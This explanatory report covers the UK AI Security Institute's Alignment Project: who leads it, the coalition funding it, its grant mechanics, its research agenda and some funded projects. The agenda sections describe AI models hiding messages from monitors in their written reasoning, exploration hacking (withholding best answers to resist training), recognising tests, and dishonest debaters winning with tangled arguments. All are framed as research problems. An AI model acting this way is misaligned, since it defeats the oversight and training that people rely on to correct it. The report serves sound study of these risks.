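# Who leads and funds the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute

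## What the fund is and who leads it

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour, as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. It had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the government announced the first 60 grants.

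Part of the difficulty is that a system can behave well in the situations its makers trained it on and badly in new ones. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In about 2022, his colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model, Sparrow, that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After they trained it on poetry as well, its factual answers stayed that way, but its poems were horribly racist.

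People can easily spot a racist poem, but it is much harder for them to check a long proof or a large program written by a system that knows more than they do. Researchers call methods for judging such work scalable oversight. The AI Security Institute justifies the fund by pointing to this problem, and on the fund's website it describes today's methods of training and controlling AI as "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

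The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support that ministers promised at the launch. The first is grants of up to £1 million, or more in some cases according to the fund's website. The second is up to £5 million in compute credits (prepaid use of computers) from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The third is venture capital, which private investors may put into companies that work on alignment. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* again listed grants and computing, and added mentorship from AISI's scientists. It no longer listed investment, although venture investors remained in the coalition of governments, companies, philanthropies and investors that backs the fund.

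### Where AISI sits in government

AISI tests leading AI models before and after their release, advises policymakers on what the models can do, and funds research into remedies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff, so the Alignment Project is a sizeable commitment but secondary to its main work of testing and research.

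When the fund opened, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments. According to the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, placed it more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that includes 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Alignment Project separately, but the project presumably moved with AISI.

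AISI's website still places it within DSIT in the footer of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), an open letter its directors published on 30 November 2026. Anyone who looks up which department is responsible for the fund may well find the old answer.

### Ministers and managers

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, spoke for the fund at its launch. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, presented the first grants on 20 February 2026, as an international AI summit in India closed. The press releases for the launch and the grants do not describe any minister choosing projects or setting the research agenda.

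Narayan is the only minister still connected with the fund after the reorganisation. He had been a junior minister at DSIT since September 2025. According to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026), he is now Minister for Artificial Intelligence, working jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and attends cabinet.

The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with AISI because the two share people and a department. Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, who used to run AISI, is its director general, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. The taskforce's stated purpose is to use AI to transform public services and raise growth, and the remit the Cabinet Office announced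 does not include funding alignment research.

Most of AISI's senior management changed in 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott as interim director in 2025, as first reported in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI who had helped set up AISI, became director, and Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By the time of the November letter, AISI was describing both men as its directors.

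A month after those appointments, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer and had played a leading part in building its technical research. She left that full-time post at the end of September, and the announcement named no replacement. AISI's "about" page lists Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and Chris Summerfield as research director, but the page predates the changes and still shows Beaumont and Leung in their old jobs.

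It is hard to tell how involved any of these managers were in the fund. At the launch, the government quoted only one AISI official, Irving. In February 2026 it quoted two ministers and an OpenAI vice-president, but nobody from AISI.

### The chief scientist and the alignment team

Irving made the public case for the fund at its launch, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and saying that progress was too slow for the pace of AI development. He wanted governments, companies, philanthropists and researchers to work on it together, across borders. In *Why I joined AISI*, he had already said that he took his first government job, after ten years in machine learning, partly because coordination was important and neglected.

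During those ten years he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He had an important early role in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Most AI companies still use some form of it. He also worked on debate, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that the honest side will have the easier task.

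The early tests of debate used people in place of AI systems. At OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who had pairs of people argue over the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, but she could not stop one of them. The dishonest debater would give a false argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the mistake, then challenge the opponent to point it out. An honest opponent could only answer that there must be a flaw somewhere. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem still has no good solution. He also said it is easy to state mathematically, which helps explain why a fund he helped to shape would seek out theorists as well as people who run experiments on models.

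Benjamin Hilton was the head of AISI's alignment team. He had previously been at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the Department for International Trade, Imperial College London and 80,000 Hours. In about September 2025, his profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, showed his AISI title and listed the posts that introduced the fund to researchers. These included the announcement and calls for work on subjects such as probabilistic methods, benchmark design and guarantees in reinforcement learning. About three months earlier, the same account had posted the alignment team's own research agenda and a sketch of how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. So the people who wrote the fund's call for research already had their own research programme in the same field.

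The two press releases and the fund's home page do not name a programme manager. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post from the time of the launch, mentions that the fund was hiring a "Strategy & Operations Associate", so AISI evidently planned for dedicated staff. The clearest statement about who ran the fund comes from Resolution, the organisation Irving went on to found: "The Alignment Team ran the £30m Alignment Project" (a sum slightly above the government's figure). This does not identify which team members handled applications, budgets or contracts.

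### Irving's new organisation

By mid-June 2026, Irving and several colleagues had started a non-profit, Sequent, with researchers from Timaeus, a group whose alignment research uses a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the founders' slogan, "alignment is not on track". Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague had founded another company named Sequent about a month earlier.

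Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants better reasons for confidence that the system will be safe. Its founders think that the AI companies' methods are mostly reactive, working until they fail and giving little insight into when that will happen. They intend to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once, using AI to do as much of the research as possible. They plan to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, a large office in Berkeley, California, and research directors who report to Irving.

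Three of the seven founders came from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. In their founding statement, the founders say that more researchers from the alignment team are joining, but they don't give names or a number. They say they chose not to join an AI company chiefly so that they could speak out if they found alignment to be harder than hoped. They don't explain why they did not continue inside government.

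There is good evidence that Irving had left AISI by the end of June 2026, though it comes from him and his interviewer, not from AISI. The exact date is unclear. The founding statement describes him as "Chief Scientist at UK AISI" and marks only his earlier employers as former ones, so he may still have held the post at the launch. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Reed (2026) says was recorded on 29 June 2026, Tom Reed, himself a former AISI employee, introduced Irving as chief scientist of Resolution and said that he had "most recently" been advising government as AISI's chief scientist. Irving objected only to the word "advising", saying he had been part of the government.

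AISI's About page still lists Irving, but the page is out of date, since it also lists Beaumont and Leung in jobs they have left. The new executives AISI introduced in August did not include a chief scientist, and no announcement since has named one. Hilton's position is also unclear. He is not one of Resolution's founders. He may still head the alignment team, be one of the unnamed recruits, or have gone somewhere else.

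In July, Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, is Resolution's only funder for now. Of the grant, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The unconditional part alone is roughly three times what the whole international coalition had gathered for the Alignment Project by February, and it includes a small share for Resolution to pass on to outside researchers. Irving has therefore gone from fronting a public alignment fund to running a private organisation with far more money.

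In February, the government promised that AISI's leading scientists in the field would mentor the researchers AISI funded. The best known of those scientists has left, and at least two members of the alignment team appear to have gone with him. This may affect the funded researchers most directly through their mentorship.

### The advisory board

The fund also has seven outside advisers, whom its website lists with a short statement from each. AISI has a separate advisory board for its work as a whole, and Yoshua Bengio belongs to both groups.

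Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are the theorists. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, directs research on resilience at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Lincoln is an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University. Both want provable guarantees of alignment, though for different reasons, and their statements are worded so similarly that they probably share a draft. Lincoln is concerned about optimisation pressure. Training pushes a system to score as highly as it can, so it will tend to find any gap in the rules it is scored by, and a safeguard has to hold up against that. Goldwasser is concerned about human attackers, for whom AI systems are an attractive target.

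The guarantee that Goldwasser and Lincoln are asking for is the hardest thing on the fund's list. In the version Resolution describes, it would be a proof that a given way of training an AI system reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for the neural networks that today's AI systems use. Resolution does not expect to produce one for neural networks. It hopes to prove something weaker, which holds only if certain assumptions about training are true.

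Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that the general aims of alignment may be simple to state, but that much research remains before they are concrete. This affects the theorists' hopes, because a property must be defined before anyone can prove that a system has it.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they turn out to be misaligned. He thinks research can clarify how severe the risks are as well as reduce them. By that standard, a project that found a danger to be smaller than feared would also be worth funding.

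Two of the board members are cognitive scientists. Marcelo Mattar, an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, thinks knowledge of human intelligence can guide the design of aligned AI and help predict how AI will affect human thinking and society. Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, hopes alignment research will help people understand themselves and each other. Bengio, another Turing Award winner, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the research institute Mila. He calls the fund's foundational research a crucial investment in preventing harmful behaviour by AI.

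The official lists give different titles for some of these people. Both press releases list Bengio as Mila's founder and scientific adviser, while the fund's website lists him as Mila's scientific director. Levine is a research scientist in the releases but a visiting research scientist on the website, where "TBC", presumably "to be confirmed", still follows her name. These small slips suggest that nobody has been checking the page closely.

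Descriptions of the board's role vary more, and here the differences matter. In July 2025 the UK government wrote that AISI led the project and that the board "guided" it. In February 2026 it wrote that the project "is led by" the board, in a release that also described AISI as spearheading it. The fund's website says the advisers "will guide the direction and research focus". Nothing else in the public record supports the literal meaning of the February wording, that seven outside academics and researchers had taken charge of the fund between those dates. The board had the same seven members on both dates, and according to Resolution, AISI's alignment team ran the fund. "Led" looks like a loose synonym for "guided", and the website's narrower description is safer to rely on. None of the three texts names a chair, mentions a vote or a veto, or records any specific advice from the board.

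## Who pays, how much and in what form

The coalition provides the money, computing resources and any investment, and the advisers contribute expertise. The coalition had ten members at launch, including AISI, and six more had joined by February 2026, when the government announced the first grants.

Of the sixteen, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the British government's main research funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a newer British body that backs projects too risky for most public funders. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so the two Canadian names on the list appear to represent one contribution.

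Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded the non-profit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. Halcyon Futures helps people start organisations that work on AI safety, and Renaissance Philanthropy designs and runs funds for donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools gifts from several donors and tries to spend them quickly. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, it has raised over $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. Schmidt Sciences, another coalition member, also lists the fund's manager on its staff (*JueYan Zhang*).

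Two members are investors. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. In *Accelerating Safely*, he described it as "a small, focused effort" to put early money into companies connected with AI safety or security. The other, Sympatico Ventures, is a venture capital firm.

| Member | Joined | Kind of body | Form of support | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
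| AISI | Launch | British government research organisation | Grants, staff time | None |
| UKRI | Launch | British public research funder | Not stated | None |
| ARIA | Launch | British agency for high-risk research | Not stated | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Launch | Canadian government body | Grants, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million |
| CIFAR | Launch | Canadian research charity | Grants | $1 million, apparently the same money |
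| Schmidt Sciences | Launch | Philanthropy | Not stated | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Launch | Philanthropy | Not stated | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Launch | Cloud computing company | Compute credits | Up to £5 million in credits |
| Anthropic | Launch | AI company | Computing | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Launch | Start-up investor | Presumably investment | None |
| OpenAI | 2026 | AI company | Cash grant | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) |
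| Microsoft | 2026 | Technology company | "Funding", no details | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Australian government body | Not stated | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 2026 | Philanthropy | Not stated | None |
| Sympatico Ventures | 2026 | Venture capital firm | Presumably investment | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | 2026 | Philanthropy | Help with running OpenAI's grant | None |

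Members do not necessarily pay. At the launch, the UK government invited newcomers to contribute research grants, computing or money for start-ups, and it published statements from several founding members. In those statements, only Amazon specified what it would provide. Charlotte Deane, who heads UKRI's council for engineering and the physical sciences, spoke of coordinating its efforts with AISI's. Nora Ammann of ARIA looked forward to "opportunities to partner". Either body may have contributed money, but neither said that it had.

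### The sums that are public

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the money added between the launch and February 2026 at £12 million. OpenAI is the only member to have announced a large cash sum of its own, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is 21% of the £27 million total and 47% of the added money. The other £6.4 million added has no named payer. Some of it presumably came from Microsoft and other new members, and some may have come from founding members who raised their contributions.

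Even less is public about the original £15 million. Canada's $1 million is the only cash contribution whose amount is public. If these are Canadian dollars, as they probably are, that is a little over £500,000. Canada's contribution and OpenAI's grant together make up about £6 million of the £27 million, less than a quarter.

The largest gap is AISI's own share. In response to a question from applicants, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) identifies the project's ultimate funder as a coalition of partners led by AISI, which DSIT funds. AISI gave no figure for its share, so it is unclear how much of the fund is public money. Probably a large part is, since DSIT has paid grants directly and no other founding member has announced cash close to the scale of the original total. But this is an inference, and Schmidt Sciences or Anthropic could have given several million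 pounds without announcing it.

At the launch, Schmidt Sciences (2025) wrote that the coalition as a whole "plans to direct up to $20 million" to research. That was about £15 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the British government treated roughly the same sum as a minimum. The same announcement mentions more than $10 million in grants to 27 projects, but those belong to Schmidt Sciences' own AI safety programme, which began earlier.

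### Cash and credits

Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in compute credits seems to have come on top of the original £15 million. The launch announcement listed it separately, and *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) introduced it with "in addition". AISI told applicants that £15 million was available for successful proposals and described a separate "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". If so, the fund opened with at least £15 million in cash and up to £5 million in compute credits.

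The makeup of the £27 million is less clear. AISI described it as the "total funding available" from its partners, which by then included Microsoft, a major seller of cloud computing. Neither AISI nor the government said whether Microsoft was giving money or credits, or whether the total counted credits. The total is less likely to include venture investment, because investors usually decide company by company and could not have known in advance how much they would spend.

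A pound of computing credit is worth less to most research teams than a pound of cash. It can pay for experiments on large models, which universities can rarely afford, but it can't pay salaries, and a mathematician who works mostly with pen and paper may have no use for it. It also costs Amazon less than its face value, because Amazon prices credits at what it charges customers, not what the computing costs to provide.

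The British government has been clearer about this mixture for another project, a laboratory it announced in October 2026 that will use AI against biological threats. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash. Nobody has published such a breakdown for the Alignment Project.

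The range of credits has also widened. At the launch the government mentioned only credits from Amazon, although Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide computing as well. The fund's website now also offers "API credits", which pay for using a company's AI models through its programming interface. Researchers can use them to experiment on commercial models whose inner workings the companies don't disclose. AISI doesn't name the supplier, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell this kind of access.

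### Available, awarded and paid

Official descriptions also differ on the status of the £27 million. In February 2026 the UK government wrote that over £27 million was "now available" and promised a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round. The same page says that applications are closed and that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

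The first description suggests that some money was left for a second round, and the second suggests that the first round used it all. AISI has not published a total of the individual awards, and the average award is equally plausible either way. Dividing the full £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, which is within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average would still be within that range if several million had been left over.

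The funders have not yet spent all the money they have awarded, because they normally pay monthly in arrears, after a project has reported on its milestones. A two-year grant awarded in early 2026 would still have more than half its payments to come at the end of that year.

### How the money reaches researchers

The coalition works more like a group of funders sharing one call for applications than a single pooled fund. Each grant agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the lead researcher's employer, so two teams in the same round can have different funders. A member can also reserve its money for researchers in its own country.

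The Canadian AI Safety Institute said at the outset that its contribution of up to $1 million was for Canadian research only and would go through CIFAR. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) names the four projects CIFAR chose, three of them led by researchers who already hold CIFAR AI chairs. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, as well as computing and expert support. The first year costs $660,000 in total, leaving $340,000 of the commitment, which would pay for a second year of two projects. Extending all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to find more money or extend only some of them.

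The four teams also belong to the Canadian institute's research programme, where Brooks counted them among sixteen projects. Both countries therefore include the same grants in their accounts of their AI safety work, so anyone adding up national spending could easily count them twice.

British public money can also go abroad. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, announced that DSIT was funding three of its research leaders for two years, with enough money for five researchers to work on the project full time. It did not publish the sum. If the grant were £1 million, the fund's usual ceiling, it would come to £100,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads.

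This grant is surprisingly long. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The shorter period may have been meant to fit the government's financial year, which ends in March, but AISI evidently didn't keep to it. The Cabinet Office presumably took on the remaining payments when it took over AISI.

OpenAI added its grant to the existing round so that more of the projects AISI had already vetted could go ahead, rather than setting up its own call or choosing a separate group of researchers. Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant. That may be its only role in the coalition, since no one has mentioned it contributing money of its own. OpenAI does not say whether Renaissance pays the researchers directly or passes the money to the British government first, or which projects the grant funds.

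Whoever pays, the money goes to the host organisation, which pays its own staff and any outside collaborators. An independent researcher may need a host to receive the grant. Under AISI's published general terms, a grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, software, travel and a share of office rent and administration. It doesn't cover lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends and the grant doesn't transfer.

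Payment in arrears is harder on a small charity with little cash than on a large university, which can cover wages for a month or two while it waits. AISI allowed one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the support for each project as a package of cash, compute credits and expert help, put together case by case. Two projects with the same cash grant could therefore cost the coalition quite different amounts.

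### Grants for non-profits, investment for companies

A university or charity normally receives a grant, while a company may receive investment in exchange for equity, a share of its ownership. This is partly because a charity has no shares to sell and puts any surplus back into its work. A company that turns an alignment method into a product could make its owners rich, and an investor who helped pay for the research will want part of the profit.

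Researchers who receive a grant own whatever they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. A venture investor may prefer to keep a valuable method from competitors, so AISI told applicants that publication rules would depend on the source of funding and that venture-backed projects might have to consider commercially sensitive information.

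British law gives companies another reason to look for private money. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 restricts public subsidies to businesses because they could give one firm an unfair advantage over its rivals. Under the fund's rules, an applicant that counts as an enterprise may be ineligible if it has already received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three financial years. An organisation counts as an enterprise if it sells goods or services on a market, so a research body that sells AI models could fall under the rule, while a university doing basic research would not. The fund's usual maximum grant is more than three times the threshold. The restriction makes AISI's offer of investment more useful, though AISI doesn't give this as its reason for the offer.

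Companies could in principle receive grants as well as investment. AISI said that certain funders would accept applications from them, but according to the official grant listing, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, they would face additional terms set by the coalition's members. AISI promised to explain later how the investment offers would work. Neither AISI nor the government mentioned any investment in a company when they announced the first 60 grants. Private investors have no duty to announce their deals, so some may have gone unreported, but there is no public sign that any have been made.

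### How large the fund is

When the fund launched, Transformer called its £15 million a meaningful addition, noting that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* said the sum "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

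Both were right, because they measured different things. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Transformer's $12 million figure covered a much narrower kind of work. The new British fund was larger than Transformer's figure but far smaller than Coefficient Giving's.

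Private giving has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the same broad area in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, roughly ten times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million).

The project is still large compared with most other funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often its compiler's best guesses, estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million in 2025, and that Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund each gave about $10 million. These figures cover one year, while some of the Alignment Project's grants run for two. The bulletin also forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. OpenAI is the largest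 publicly known cash contributor to the Alignment Project, and its $7.5 million is 3% of that amount.

The natural comparison in British public research is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within safe limits. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The Alignment Project's funding started at about a quarter of that amount and has grown to almost half.

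The £59 million is an announced budget, and ARIA has since changed its plans. It had intended to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the programme would need. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that the programme's leaders now expected ordinary AI models to have many of those abilities soon, and that they had stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists that part of the programme as cancelled.

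The British government has also increased its spending on AISI itself. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported an additional £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 budget, more than four times what the whole coalition had raised for the Alignment Project.

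## What research the fund asked for and what it chose

AISI invited researchers to apply for this money if their work related to either the question of how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even if they attempt them, or the question of how to design systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place. The Alignment Project called the first question "AI control" and the second "AI alignment" on the Alignment Forum. AI control is the practical study of how to prevent catastrophe when nobody can be sure that a system is aligned.

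### From theory to experiment

AISI wrote its agenda partly for specialists who had never worked on AI safety. In *Our priority research areas*, it advises them to go straight to their own subject and welcomes proposals on problems not listed there. The published sequence, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, covers eleven areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

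The first research area is information theory and cryptography. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it, but a model might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. One question in UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* is whether there is a mathematical limit on how much a model could hide. The most secure hiding methods usually need deeper computation than a language model's internal processing allows, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them.

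The next area is complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is about when a weak but trusted checker can rely on information from a stronger, untrusted system.

The economics questions often start from a known result and remove an assumption. For example, when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, the best contract can be one that pays the worker a share of the output. That holds only if the worker can't severely harm the employer. An AI system might be able to, so UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what the best arrangement would be in that case.

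UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes the problem of estimating how often a model will fail when the failure is too rare to turn up in a random sample. Learning theorists try to explain why two training runs with the same design can produce one model that memorises its examples and another that finds a general rule. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers the question of which training choices make a helpful model more likely than a deceptive one.

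Research on reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, lies between theory and experiment. A system could hold back its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes deliberately training a model to do this and then testing ways to prevent it.

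The remaining areas are more empirical. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether models would learn better from human ratings if training gave more weight to those the raters felt confident about. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether every model that lies must use the same internal mechanisms, which a lie detector could look for. Benchmark design covers how to build tests, including the problem of how much a test can reveal if the model recognises it as one.

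Post-training covers the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour. One method trains a model to make its answers agree with one another, without human labels, and has nearly matched training with labels. But UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* points out that nobody knows whether agreement across a fixed number of questions makes a model consistent overall. A model could also be consistent and still misaligned, so AISI wants to know whether the method can correct a model that starts out misaligned. AI control is the last area on the list.

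### Debate and the honest debater

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, appears in at least six of the eleven areas. The judge picks the side that gave the more truthful and useful information, and the systems learn by playing against themselves. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can point to the step that fails, so the judge only has to check that step rather than follow the whole argument.

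A complexity theorist sees this as a game and asks whether the honest debater wins when both debaters play as well as they can. The tangled arguments in Barnes's experiments suggest that the honest one may not.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, proposed prover-estimator debate, a version that gives the second debater an easier job. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the two argue about that claim.

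Suppose the prover offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and all must hold, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because it can't locate the mistake either. So the tangled argument is unconvincing, even though nobody has found the flaw.

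An honest argument of 100 steps could fail in the same way. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument can be stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence, because it can survive a mistake in one of them. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. If a system misunderstands the question at the start, for example, all the evidence it gathers afterwards may be useless.

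Independence is also hard to check. An AI system could present ten pieces of evidence that all go back to one source. Adding human judges may not help much, because people tend to share the same biases.

Another problem is that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and invites applicants to prove it or find a counterexample.

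UK AISI writes that debate and its main variants are all "insufficient in at least some way" and asks applicants to improve them. One specific task is to restore the direct counterarguments that prover-estimator debate dropped from the original game, without also bringing back the tangled arguments.

A better set of rules would still leave some problems for learning theorists. The theorems guarantee the right result in all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions will get about a thousand wrong, and a hostile system might be able to choose which ones. UK AISI asks whether anything can limit what a system does in those cases. The theorems also apply to debaters that have already learned to play as well as they can, and real training may stop short of that. For example, a debater that practises exploration hacking could know of a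 fatal counterargument and never use it.

Experiments were well behind the theory when AISI wrote the agenda. Researchers had tested language models with rules close to the original game, but not with the newer probabilistic rules. Even with the leading models, they had struggled to show a benefit beyond a very short exchange, according to UK AISI. People can stand in for the models in some experiments but not in others, such as those where a debater cross-examines a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate.

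### The projects

The 60 funded projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. AISI linked to a full list of awardees and described three of the projects. Universities and research institutes have described at least eight more, including two in Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and one in the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). The table's last column is a judgement about where each project fits best in the agenda.

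| Lead researchers | Institution | Subject | Closest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | LawZero | An AI system that explains and predicts but has little agency | Probabilistic methods |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics and game theory |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | More predictable training | Learning theory |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Estimating rare failures | Probabilistic methods |
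| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that notice they are being tested | Interpretability, benchmark design |
| Zhijing Jin | Toronto | Guarantees for groups of AI systems | Economics and game theory |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Correcting a model after release | Post-training |
| Yonatan Kahn | Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | Learning theory |
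| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Learning theory |
| John Duchi | Stanford | Data that reflect people's honest preferences | Learning theory |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse, Northwestern | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Economics and game theory |

Nine of these eleven projects fit best in the theoretical areas, and none of the published descriptions mentions debate. But the eleven come from only four countries, none of them the UK, so they are probably not typical of the whole round.

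LawZero, the non-profit that the adviser Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to build **Scientist AI**, a system that helps people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. According to UK AISI, one part of the system records where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. Another part proposes hypotheses and a third checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

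The agenda had already listed Scientist AI as a subject, with more of the mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the highest-scoring answer. UK AISI describes an alternative that produces answers in proportion to their scores. If one explanation scores 3 and its only rival scores 1, the system should give the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, which keeps its uncertainty visible. But it is hard to tell whether a trained system has reached the right proportions, and calculating them exactly can take exponential time. A practical Scientist AI would therefore have to approximate them, and somebody would have to show that the approximation was good enough.

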